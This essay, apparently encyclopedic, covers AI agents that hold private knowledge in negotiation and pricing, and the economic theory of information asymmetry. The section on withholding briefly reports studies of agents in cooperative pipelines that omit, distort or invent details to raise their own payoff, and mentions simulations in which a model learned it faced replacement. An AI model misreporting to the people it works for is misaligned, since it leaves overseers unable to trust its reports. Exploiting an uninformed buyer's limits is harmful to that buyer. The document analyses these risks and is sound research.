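# Private knowledge held by AI systems and the risks for those it is used against

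## What private knowledge is and how an AI system comes by it

Private knowledge, or private information, is something that one party to an interaction knows and another does not, and that bears on the outcome. Economists have studied it since at least the 1960s, mostly in markets where people deal with each other. It now concerns AI researchers too, because software buys, sells, sets prices and reads mail for people and firms, and in the process acquires facts that the other side lacks. Here, saying that a system "knows" a fact means only that the fact is available to it and can change what it does.

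A buyer offers 500 dollars for a product but would pay 1,000 if pressed. The buyer's software has both figures because it must decide when to accept, counter or walk away. If the seller's software obtains the higher figure, the seller can refuse 500 with little fear of losing the sale and ask for 950. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that the facts an agent needs to represent someone are not necessarily facts the other side should have.

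The 1,000 dollars is the buyer's reservation price, the highest price the buyer will pay. The seller's reservation price is the lowest it will accept, say 400 dollars. The difference, 600 dollars, is the surplus, the gain that the deal creates. If the buyer values the product at v, the seller's limit is c and they settle on a price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. These add up to v − c whatever the price. At 500 dollars the buyer gains 500 and the seller 100; at 950 the buyer gains 50 and the seller 550. If knowing the buyer's limit lets the seller raise the price from 500 to 950, the seller gains 450 dollars at the buyer's expense and the surplus stays the same. The knowledge can also destroy the surplus if it leads the seller to hold out for 990 and the buyer walks away in disgust. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish value discovery, in which information helps the parties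 find a deal worth making, from value capture, in which it helps one of them take more of the gain.

The buyer and the seller are principals, the people or firms an agent acts for. Each principal's counterparties are the other principal and that principal's agent. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that takes actions such as making offers, trading or sending messages. An AI system's operator is whoever deploys it and sets its task. The operator is often also the principal, but when a shopper uses a store's own assistant, the operator is the store, which has a stake in the sale.

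The informed party is the side that holds a given piece of private information, and the uninformed party is the side that lacks it. These labels apply to one fact at a time. The ceiling of 1,000 was at first the buyer's private information. Once the seller's agent has it, the seller knows both limits, while the buyer knows only its own and is unaware that the seller knows the ceiling. An information policy is a rule that sets who in an interaction learns what, and in how much detail. In this deal, it might give the seller's agent the exact ceiling, only the fact that some price would suit both sides, or nothing. It might also give both exact limits only to a mediator.

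The state in which the parties know different amounts is an information asymmetry. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, define it as the situation where "interacting agents possess different levels of information bearing on a joint action". They put it first among seven risk factors, mechanisms that can lead a group of AI agents into failure largely regardless of what each agent is after. The other six are:

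- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another and produce feedback loops;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make promises that others believe;
- emergent agency, where a collection of systems acquires goals or abilities that no member has;
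- multi-agent security, where groups of agents open new lines of attack.

The failures are miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents that do not, and collusion between agents that ought to compete. The factors overlap. For example, an information asymmetry may start a conflict, feedback loops may escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep the agents from settling it. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, said most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, referring to large populations of advanced agents. The simpler case of one automated negotiator facing a less informed human had already emerged. Erdogan and colleagues cite a 2022 account of Walmart's automated bargaining with suppliers.

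### When a difference in knowledge becomes a risk

People who deal with each other almost never know the same things, and this is usually harmless. It puts the uninformed party at risk when the knowledge they lack is relevant to a joint decision, the parties' interests diverge, and the uninformed party cannot check what they are told.

Relevance is the easiest to see. A seller's agent gains an advantage in selling a laptop from knowing that the buyer needs it by Monday, but not from knowing her shoe size.

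How much honest talk can achieve depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who observes a number, such as the quality of a good, and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines both sides' payoffs. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reports only which interval the number falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver's expected payoff from the most informative such equilibrium rises as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium conveys any information, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024). Haggling is close to zero-sum, since every dollar off the price passes from seller to buyer, but not fully so, because both would rather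 have a deal than none.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with a common goal can still fail when there is too much information to convey or too little time to convey it, though such failures don't involve exploitation.

Theorists have mostly worked with two extremes in whether claims can be checked, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* compares. In models of verifiable disclosure, a party can keep quiet but cannot lie, while in models of cheap talk it can lie without penalty. The seller's agent in the 500-dollar deal is close to the second extreme, because it can write that it will not go below 900 and the buyer cannot test that. The lack of a check can hurt the informed side too. The owner of a sound used car would gladly prove its condition but cannot, and the buyer has no reason to take the owner's word. Adverse selection begins with this problem. It is the loss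 an uninformed party suffers because the offers it attracts are disproportionately bad, as in the car market that George Akerlof described in 1970.

In medicine, one of the conditions does not hold. In a 1963 article on medical care in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Kenneth Arrow described how the physician knows far more than the patient about what a treatment will do, and both are aware of it. The knowledge bears on a decision they make together. The patient cannot try the treatment beforehand or fully enforce a standard of care, and is as exposed as the buyer in both respects. Yet patients look for the doctor who knows most, because they expect the doctor to use that knowledge for them. Arrow traced several customs of the profession to this expectation. Physicians hardly advertised, did not openly compete on price, and were supposed to keep self-interest out of their advice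 on further treatment.

The same expertise can do damage when the expert's interests differ from those of the people relying on it. Arrow noted that an insurer relies on the physician to certify that a treatment is necessary, while the physician may find it convenient, or pleasing to the patient, to prescribe costlier drugs and more frequent visits. The insurer pays for these but knows less than the physician about whether they are needed. A check can protect the less informed party even if the interests still differ. Arrow imagined an ideal insurance under which patients in effect pay only for results, and so have no reason to worry about what the doctor knows. A second opinion gives a little of the same protection. Some gaps in knowledge make little difference. A producer always knows more than the customer about how it makes a product, but the customer can usually judge the product's use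 nearly as well.

Arrow did not assume that professional ethics constrained physicians as much in practice as in theory. An AI system in the doctor's position belongs to no such profession, so a great deal depends on whose interests the operator built it to serve.

### Six routes to private knowledge

The seller's agent got the figure of 1,000 from somewhere, and the route matters, because it determines who could have stopped it.

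The simplest way for an agent to gain private knowledge is for someone to tell it. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market called Project Deal. About seventy people told agents running on Claude, the company's language model, what they wanted to buy or sell and what prices they hoped for or would pay. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than 4,000 dollars. Each agent needed its instructions to negotiate, and they contained facts that would have been useful to the other side. A shopper who types "up to 1,000 if I have to" into an assistant likewise tells it her limit, and if the assistant belongs to the shop, she may have revealed that limit to the seller.

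An agent may also see things sooner, or in more places. A haulier who takes a phone call about a load may know little beyond the rate on offer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents from the firm HappyRobot that negotiate such rates for freight companies including DHL and Ryder, using live offers and real-time market data. It also describes retail software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. The report cites the vendors' own pages for both, which are good evidence that the products exist but no evidence that a haulier got a worse rate.

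An AI system can use records of other people to estimate something a person has not disclosed. Suppose a seller that will accept no less than 400 meets two kinds of buyer and cannot tell them apart. Some would pay up to 1,000 and the rest up to 600. If the seller asks 600, everyone buys and it earns 200 on each sale. If it asks 1,000, it earns 600 on each sale, but only the fraction β of buyers with the higher limit will buy, so it averages 600β per buyer. The higher price earns more when β exceeds one third. Now suppose past sales show that half of the people with a particular buyer's postcode, phone and browsing history would pay 1,000. Asking 1,000 then earns an average of 300 per buyer, so the seller asks that price, and the half who would have paid only 600 don't buy. The seller has only an even chance of being right about any one buyer's limit, but it still earns more on average by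 acting on the estimate. Setting a price for one person from data about that person is personalised pricing. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in several laws.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, gives the supplier's agent such a β, the prior probability that the buyer has high demand, and tells it to infer the rest from the buyer's behaviour. Hagglers learn in the same way, by making an offer and seeing the response. If the seller asks 900 and the buyer counters with 700, the buyer's ceiling is at least 700. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), neither side sees the other's limit or knows whether any price would suit them both, and each has to find out by negotiating.

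A buyer's opening offer alone can reveal a lot about its budget. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller's agent against three buyers at a time. It drew every buyer's first offer from a band of 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, regardless of budget, so that the seller could not spot the high-budget buyers on the first turn and had to draw the budgets out in conversation. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, instructs the buyer's agent to infer its counterpart's hidden type from prices and wording, and never to reveal its own limit. Probing is part of the task in all these designs, so they do not show whether an agent would do it unasked.

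An AI system doing delegated work may come across facts that nobody meant to give it. For example, an assistant searching a mailbox for an invoice may read that the firm has to sell its warehouse by Friday. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains how this works when a supervising agent divides a task among other agents. Each agent given part of the task works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once. Other agents don't see what it has read there unless it passes the information on.

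An AI system's own workings are the last source of its private knowledge. Someone who offers an inherited camera to a dealer's chat agent may not know that collectors want that model, while the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may encode that fact. Rauba and colleagues observe that even a person who can read out every weight will struggle to work out what the weights compute together. A system's reasoning can also be private. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supplier puts its reasoning and its belief about the buyer's type in a private part of its reply, and the buyer sees only the public part, which contains the offer and a short message. Whoever keeps the logs can read the private part too, at least while models reason in readable text. Rauba and colleagues expect inspection to get harder if the reasoning moves into internal numerical states.

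### Reasoning better, and withholding from one's own side

An agent can gain an advantage over its counterparty without private information, as a stronger chess player does when both players see the same board. Reid and colleagues combine information and capability in a single risk factor, but their definition distinguishes unequal access to strategically useful information from unequal capability to use it. One can tell the two apart by giving both sides the same facts and running the deal again. Any advantage that remains comes from reasoning, and disclosure, which closes a gap in information, would not remove it. The distinction can blur, because a strong reasoner may work out a ceiling that a weak one misses, even when both see the same four offers, and it then knows more. Reid and colleagues also remark that the stronger agent is better placed to find a flaw in the other side's agent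 and build a strategy on it.

The kind of risk also depends on whom the knowledge is used against. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate risks. In "information asymmetry exploitation", an agent knows a counterpart's constraints and uses them to anchor its offers and take as much of the surplus as it can. In "strategic information withholding or misreporting", an agent in a cooperative pipeline omits, distorts or invents details to raise its own payoff. The next agent acts on the misleading report, and the cooperation looks successful from outside.

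An agent that withholds its findings from its own firm hurts that firm, which then has a strong reason to investigate. The firm has less reason to address exploitation, such as its agent extracting an extra 450 dollars from a stranger, because the harm falls on an outsider.

Economists call withholding information from one's own principal a principal-agent problem, and Rauba and colleagues want researchers to treat it as one. They divide it into hidden information, which the agent holds before the principal hands over the task, and hidden action, which the principal cannot observe afterwards. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what it gets. They agree that this information asymmetry is harmless as long as the agents' incentives are fully aligned and their reports are truthful. Their argument therefore depends on agents acquiring goals of their own, and part of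 their evidence that this happens comes from simulations in which a model learned that it faced replacement.

### What AI changes

Sellers have always sized up their customers, and AI mainly makes this cheaper. A salesman works on one customer at a time, but software copies easily, as Hammond and colleagues note, so one expensive round of training can serve millions of instances. Pricing software can respond to a rival several times in a morning. Reid and colleagues warn that an asymmetry can widen over repeated dealings, and a system that keeps its records can draw on last year's negotiation. Estimating the most a buyer would pay used to be worth an expert's time only when the sale was large, but a model can do it in passing, which makes it worthwhile for small purchases.

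In principle, buyers can use all of this too. Erdogan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56 per cent of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the previous year. But an AI that helps with a budget does much less for a buyer than one that negotiates. Reid and colleagues report that the firm Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, while humans still negotiate for the suppliers. As long as adoption is this uneven, cheap inference favours whoever adopted AI first.

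AI does not change the reasons for keeping a secret. A party that does not know the other side's limit must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, and sometimes it will ask for too much and lose a deal that would have suited both. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, and conclude that general advances in AI may not fix them by default. For the same reason, they expect many of the methods people have developed to cope with unequal knowledge in human economies to work for AI agents too.

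### What each kind of evidence can show

Erdogan and colleagues rightly treat it as an empirical question whether a language model bargains like the rational agent in economic theory, because the theory can prove only that a loss follows from stated assumptions.

Experiments with language-model agents are good at isolating causes because the researchers hold the model, instructions and rules fixed and vary only what each agent knows. They can also score the results exactly because they set the reservation prices themselves. But the markets are invented, and the models go out of date quickly. Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well such simulations match real deployment.

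Tests of what AI systems infer about people compare a system's guesses with the truth. They measure what an operator could know, which may be far more than any operator uses. Trading records cover real-money trades and give precise times, so an analyst can see who acted first and how much they earned by doing so. But the machines that trade are often narrow programs built for speed, and their counterparties are often professionals, so the results may not apply to a shopper dealing with a chatbot.

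Field studies and official investigations examine prices, rents and wages that people actually paid or received. But the firm holds the records of what information its software had, so the investigator also starts out uninformed, and a difference in price can have innocent causes. Failures by AI agents are even harder to count. Reid and colleagues find that real-world data on them is scarce, because public databases record a harm only once it is public, and companies have a reputational reason not to disclose it. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are few.

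## Theory: what unequal knowledge does to a single deal

Unequal knowledge can leave someone with a worse share of the surplus, like the buyer who pays 950 dollars instead of 500. It can also prevent a trade even when some price would have suited both sides. A change in who knows what can reduce one of these harms and increase the other.

Economists and political scientists have analyzed both harms with small models in which the parties know the odds and each does the best it can for itself. Only one of the models below concerns software, but the others apply to any party, human or machine, that fits their assumptions.

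### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his main example, restated in dollars, each car is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with every value in that range equally likely. Any car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so one worth $1,000 to its owner is worth $1,500 to a buyer. If buyers have enough money, every car should change hands. But owners know what their own cars are worth and buyers know only the range, so all cars have to sell at the same price.

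Suppose the price is 1,500. Owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The cars on offer are worth an average of 750 to their owners and 1,125 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1,500. If the price falls to 1,125, more of the better cars leave the market, and the rest are worth an average of about 844 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2,000, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer. Above 2,000, every car is on offer, but the average one is still worth only 1,500 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, and the lost gain from trade averages 500 dollars per car.

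Akerlof distinguished two costs of dishonest selling: the amount a cheated buyer overpays, and the honest trade that dishonest sellers drive out. In his example nobody buys, so nobody is cheated and the whole cost is lost trade. The owner of a good car loses because he can't sell it, even though he knows more about it than any buyer.

Ignorance alone would not have this effect. Akerlof noted that if owners and buyers share an estimate of each car's quality, the market works as well as it does when both know the quality. If neither owners nor buyers knew whether a car was any good, each car would be worth 1,000 to its owner and 1,500 to a buyer, so all the cars could sell at 1,250.

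Trade in this example collapses completely only because the worst car is worth nothing and buyers value a car at less than twice what its owner does. If the worst car were worth 500 to its owner, a price of 1,500 would hold, because the cars on offer would be worth an average of 1,000 to their owners and 1,500 to buyers. Two thirds of all cars would sell. If the worst car were worth 1,000, all the cars would sell at 2,000. The example also leaves out inspections, warranties and reputations. Akerlof pointed out that a merchant who can identify and guarantee quality may earn as much as the whole gap between what buyers would pay and what owners would take. An appraisal system that buyers trusted would likewise restore trade, and its operator could keep most of the gain.

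Buyers can hold the private knowledge too. Akerlof's example was medical insurance for people over 65, who know more about their own health than the insurer does. As the premium rises, healthier people stop applying, so the remaining applicants are sicker on average. He cited a 1956 survey of 2,809 American families in which hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 per cent of those over 65. He claimed only that such figures are consistent with his account. That is about as much as they can support, because most medical insurance came through group schemes tied to employment, so retirement would also reduce coverage.

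### Hidden willingness to pay

Now suppose the buyers have the private knowledge and the seller sets the price. The product costs nothing to make, and the buyers' reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller who knows only this range must charge everyone the same price. At a price p, a fraction 1 − p of the buyers will buy, so the seller earns p(1 − p) averaged over all buyers, which is highest at p = 0.5. At that price, half of them buy and the seller earns 0.25. Those who buy value the product at 0.75 on average, so they gain an average of 0.25 each, or 0.125 averaged over all buyers. The other half value it at 0.25 on average, so a possible gain of 0.125, again averaged over all buyers, is lost because they don't buy.

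A seller who knows every buyer's reservation price charges each buyer exactly that. Everyone buys, and the seller takes the whole surplus of 0.5, leaving buyers with none. The seller earns 0.25 more than under the single price. Half of that gain is surplus that existing buyers would have kept, and half comes from sales that the single price had ruled out.

Most sellers know something in between, and the theory then allows a wide range of results. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) considers a seller who uses information to sort buyers into groups and sets a separate price for each group. The only limits are that buyers as a whole cannot lose, the seller cannot earn less than it would with a single price, and the two together cannot get more than the total gain from serving everyone. Every combination of gains within those limits can result from some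 way of sorting buyers. If reservation prices range evenly from 0 to 1, partial knowledge can therefore double the buyers' gain from 0.125 to 0.25, or reduce it to zero.

The working-paper version, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), has an example with five possible values, scaled here to 225 buyers. Forty-five value the product at 1 dollar, 45 at 2 dollars, and so on up to 5. The seller's best single price is 3 dollars. The seller then earns 405 dollars, the buyers gain 135, and 135 is lost because those who value the product at 1 or 2 dollars don't buy it. Groups A, B and C below are the paper's sorting that is best for buyers. Groups D and E are one of the sortings that are worst for them.

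| Group | Value it at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 5 | Seller's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 25 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 45 | 5 |

In group A, a price of 1 dollar brings in 81 dollars from 81 buyers, and a price of 3 brings in the same amount from 27 buyers, so the seller loses nothing by charging 1. One more low-value buyer would make 1 the better price. Across groups A, B and C, the seller still earns 405 dollars, but everyone buys, nobody pays more than the old price of 3, and the buyers gain 270. When buyers are sorted into D and E instead, the seller also earns 405 dollars, but it sells only to the 90 people who value the product at 4 or 5 and charges each of them their full value, and 270 dollars of the possible gain is lost.

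In both cases the seller knows more than before but earns the same. The cases differ in which buyers are grouped together. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a company selling consumer data to sellers would want to sell as much of it as it could, while one that wanted to help consumers would release a carefully chosen part. The outcome therefore depends on what information is released and who decides. Of the 45 people who value the product at 5 dollars, 9 pay 1 dollar, 24 pay 2 and 12 pay 3. Bergemann and colleagues add that a buyer who understood this would have a reason to pose as someone with a lower value, even to an intermediary on the buyers' side.

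Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a supporting proposition, that one group per price is always enough, but the three limits stand. They depend on strong assumptions about the market, namely that a single seller sets a take-it-or-leave-it price and each buyer wants one unit. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024) study nonlinear pricing, where the price per unit varies with how much the buyer buys, and give conditions under which some sorting benefits all consumers.

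A real seller can also sort people only by characteristics it can observe. Bergemann and colleagues recall a 1920 result from the economist Arthur Pigou, who considered two groups with straight-line demand, both of which bought at the single price. Charging the groups different prices left the total quantity sold unchanged but lowered the total gain, because some people who valued the product highly were replaced by others who valued it less. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether personalised prices help or hurt buyers overall, so answering that question requires evidence on actual prices.

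*Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (Ba, Mendelson and Zhu, 2020) models a voice assistant that has the seller's knowledge. The assistant offers a shopper one product at a time, names a price, and moves to the next product if she refuses, until she buys or runs out of patience. It can use her request and profile to estimate part of each product's value to her. Only she learns the rest, when she examines the product. If the assistant maximises the seller's profit and the private part of her value follows an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the seller and the shopper each get half of the surplus, regardless of her patience or the products.

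If a single product costs nothing to supply, the estimated part is zero and the private part averages 1, the best price is 1. The shopper buys with a probability of 37 per cent, and when she does, the seller gets 1 and she gains 1 on average. Each side therefore expects 0.37, and the remaining 0.26 of the possible gain is lost. Ba and colleagues then kept the average of the private part at 1 but reduced its spread, which left the assistant less to guess. In their numerical example with six products, the seller's share of the surplus rose steadily from one half, reaching all of it when the shopper had no private information left. With one product, she would then always buy at a price of 1, and her expected gain would fall from 0.37 to zero.

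They also modelled an assistant that serves the shopper. It sells everything at cost, so the seller earns no profit. The result is only partly encouraging for shoppers, because the assistant in the model sets the prices itself. A shopper's own assistant can only accept, refuse or look elsewhere, and a store has little reason to install an assistant that sells its goods at cost.

### Both limits hidden

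In most haggling each side knows its own limit and has to guess the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could make such a pair trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They proved that none can, given these assumptions:

- Each side knows its own value, and the two values are statistically independent.
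- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so the parties cannot be certain that a deal is worth making.
- Both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.

This problem differs from the used-car example because the two sides' valuations are independent. The owner's knowledge of a used car would help a buyer judge what the car is worth to her. Here each side already knows what the object is worth to itself, so the other side's private knowledge bears only on the price.

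The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every bargaining procedure. For any procedure, one can imagine a mediator who receives a confidential report of each party's value and then plays the strategy that party would have used at that value. The outcome is the same, and neither party gains by lying, because the mediator would then play a strategy meant for a different value, which would serve that party no better. So it is enough to study procedures in which each party does best by reporting its value honestly.

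A buyer willing to pay up to 1,000 dollars is tempted to report a limit of 700 to get a lower price, and the seller is tempted to exaggerate the lowest price they would accept. The simplest way to remove both temptations is to make each side's price independent of its own report. The buyer pays what the seller reported, and the seller receives what the buyer reported. With limits of 1,000 and 400, the buyer pays 400 and the seller receives 1,000, so someone outside the deal has to supply the other 600, which is the entire surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would keep both sides honest and let every worthwhile deal go through when both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is 1/6 per pair, exactly the average surplus available. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail so that people have a reason not to lie.

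Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure in which private knowledge can prevent a deal that would suit both sides. Buyer and seller each write down a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two; otherwise there is no deal. When each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 dollars, there is an equilibrium in which a seller whose limit is c asks for 2c/3 + 250 and a buyer whose limit is v offers 2v/3 + 83. A seller with a limit of 400 therefore asks for 517. A buyer with a limit of 1,000 offers 750, and they trade at about 633. A buyer with a limit of 600 offers only 483, so there is no deal, although any price between 400 and 600 would have suited both.

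In general the two trade only if their limits are at least 250 apart, a quarter of the range, so 44 per cent of the deals worth making are lost. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties still realise 27/32, about 84 per cent, of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that with these values no other procedure does better on average. More skilled negotiators on both sides would not recover the missing 16 per cent, because neither side has made a mistake.

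Simple rules can come fairly close. If a third party fixed the price at 500 in advance and let each side accept or refuse, the same buyers and sellers would realise 75 per cent of the possible surplus. More generally, McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains as long as the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

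The theorem depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a case where fully efficient trade is possible because the values do not fill a range. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and each is equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, since the only one is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. Adding even a small chance of all the values in between makes full efficiency impossible again. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money is worth the same to people whatever they have, and found that fully efficient trade becomes possible if preferences do not respond too strongly to the private information. In a later version, they add that enough aversion to risk can also make it possible. Competition shrinks the losses too, though this does not help a lone buyer facing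 a lone seller, or their two agents in a private chat. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists a series of earlier proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

Now suppose the seller's agent learns the buyer's limit and can make one final offer. It asks for a dollar less than that limit whenever this price exceeds the seller's own limit, and the buyer accepts. Every worthwhile deal goes through. On the scale of 0 to 1,000, the average surplus per pair rises from 141 dollars to 167, but the buyer's share falls from 70 dollars to almost nothing. Anyone who measured only the number of completed deals would see an improvement and miss the harm to buyers.

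### When the alternative to a deal is a fight

A failed negotiation over a dispute can do more harm than a failed car sale, because it may lead to a lawsuit, a strike or a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because both states lose something by fighting, there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to war. He gave two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

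The first reason involves unequal knowledge, and a small example shows how it works. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 20. The rival wins half the time if it is weak and 80 per cent of the time if it is strong. A weak rival therefore expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, and a strong one 80 − 20 = 60. The other side expects 30 from fighting a weak rival and 0 from a strong one. Because a fight costs the two sides 40 in total, there is always a settlement that both would prefer. Both gain if a weak rival gets anything between 30 and 70, or a strong one anything between 60 and 100.

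The other side doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, and it can make only one offer. If it offers 60, either kind of rival accepts and it keeps 40. If it offers 30, a weak rival accepts and it keeps 70, but a strong rival rejects the offer and fights, which leaves the side that made the offer with nothing. If q is the chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth 70(1 − q) on average. That beats 40 whenever q is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At q = 0.3 the low offer is worth 49, so a sensible side makes it, and three times in ten the result is a fight that an offer of 60 would have prevented.

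The strong rival can't simply announce its strength, because a weak one would make the same claim to try to get an offer of 60 instead of 30. Proof would help, but a state that reveals its war plans, or a litigant that reveals its best evidence, may weaken its position.

If the uninformed side acquires a system that can tell strong rivals from weak ones, it can offer each kind just enough to avoid a fight. At q = 0.3, this raises its average result from 49 to 61. Rivals get what they got before, 30 if weak and 60 if strong, so the whole gain comes from avoiding fights. At q = 0.5, there were no fights to avoid, because the cautious side was already offering everyone 60. The system still raises that side's average result from 40 to 55, but the entire gain comes from weak rivals, who now get 30 instead of 60. Whether the system prevents fights or reduces weak rivals' share depends only on what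 people believed beforehand.

Secrets are therefore poor predictors of conflict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute ends in war is close to random. In the example, too, the rival has the same secret at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.3, but it can lead to a fight only at q = 0.3, and only if the rival is strong. The example also assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and a prize that the sides can divide. With several rounds of offers, a refusal would itself reveal information.

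### Whether knowing more can hurt

The system for recognising strong rivals helped the side that owned it at both values of q. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that a more informative source never lowers the best average result that someone deciding alone can reach, whatever the decision. Intuitively, this is because they can always ignore what they have learned. A seller whose buyers only accept or refuse a price is in effect deciding alone, so no sorting of the 225 buyers could push its earnings below 405 dollars.

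The argument fails once other people respond to what someone knows. In the earlier example, car owners who have never examined their cars sell them at 1,250, for an average gain of 250. If one owner secretly has his car inspected, he can keep it if it is worth more than 1,250 to him and sell it if it is worth less, which raises his average gain to about 391. But if buyers come to expect all owners to do this, nothing sells, as in Akerlof's example, and every owner's gain falls to zero. An owner could promise to ignore the inspector's report, but buyers have no reason to believe him. Even an owner who never ordered an inspection cannot sell unless he can prove it. Similarly, if a store's assistant has no access to a shopper's messages but the store cannot prove this, she will be as guarded with it as with an assistant that does have access.

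In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can leave everyone worse off even when everyone receives it. Suppose two farmers each own a field, and they know that one of the fields will fail this year, with equal odds for each. The good field will yield 100 and the bad one nothing. Both farmers dislike risk, so in spring they agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50. But if a perfectly accurate forecast is published before they sign, the farmer with the good field will refuse to share. Before the forecast, then, each farmer faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a certain 50, and both would pay to stop its publication.

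The forecast does not change the total harvest, so the farmers lose only because they can no longer share the risk. This loss depends on their dislike of risk, which the models of Akerlof and of Myerson and Satterthwaite leave out, and on the forecast arriving before they signed. A later forecast would have done no harm and might have helped them decide which field to tend. Insurance against illness also works by sharing risk, so a system that predicts illness accurately could do the same harm to people who have not yet bought cover, even if they and their insurers received the same prediction.

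## Theory: learning the other side's secrets over repeated dealings

A seller who deals with the same buyer many times can learn her reservation price, the most she will pay, without anyone disclosing it, because each answer she gives to a price narrows the range it can lie in. Suppose the product costs nothing to supply and the buyer wants one unit each time, always with the same limit of 0.70. The seller has no private information about her and knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1. The seller's software always offers the midpoint of the remaining range. She accepts 0.5, refuses 0.75, then accepts 0.625 and 0.6875. After these four offers, the seller knows that her limit is between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each offer halves the range, so ten would find the limit to within a thousandth.

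### What the search costs the seller

The four offers bring in 1.81. A seller who knew the limit would have charged 0.70 each time and earned 2.80. The difference, 0.99, is the seller's regret, meaning the revenue it lost by not knowing the limit. Most of it, 0.70, comes from the one refusal. A price even slightly above the limit loses the whole sale, which is much worse than charging slightly too little. The buyer would also refuse the next halving price, about 0.72, and the seller would lose as much from that refusal as from underpricing 56 sales at 0.6875.

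In 2003 the computer scientists Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton found a search method that leads to far fewer refusals. Their paper later won the IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2003 Award for starting the study of sellers who learn from the prices they post. Paes Leme and Schneider restate the method in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018). If the remaining range has width w, the seller raises its price from the bottom of the range in steps of about w² until the buyer refuses. The refusal narrows the range to about w², which is a much bigger cut than halving once w is small. The seller loses little on the accepted prices, because each is at most w too low and there are at most about 1/w of them.

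When the buyer's value is 0.70, the seller again asks 0.5 and then 0.75. She refuses 0.75, so it asks 0.5625, 0.625 and 0.6875, and then raises the price by 1/256 at a time until she refuses 0.703. In total, the seller makes nine offers, two of which are refused, and loses 1.84. Halving reaches the same range in eight offers, but three are refused and the loss is 2.39.

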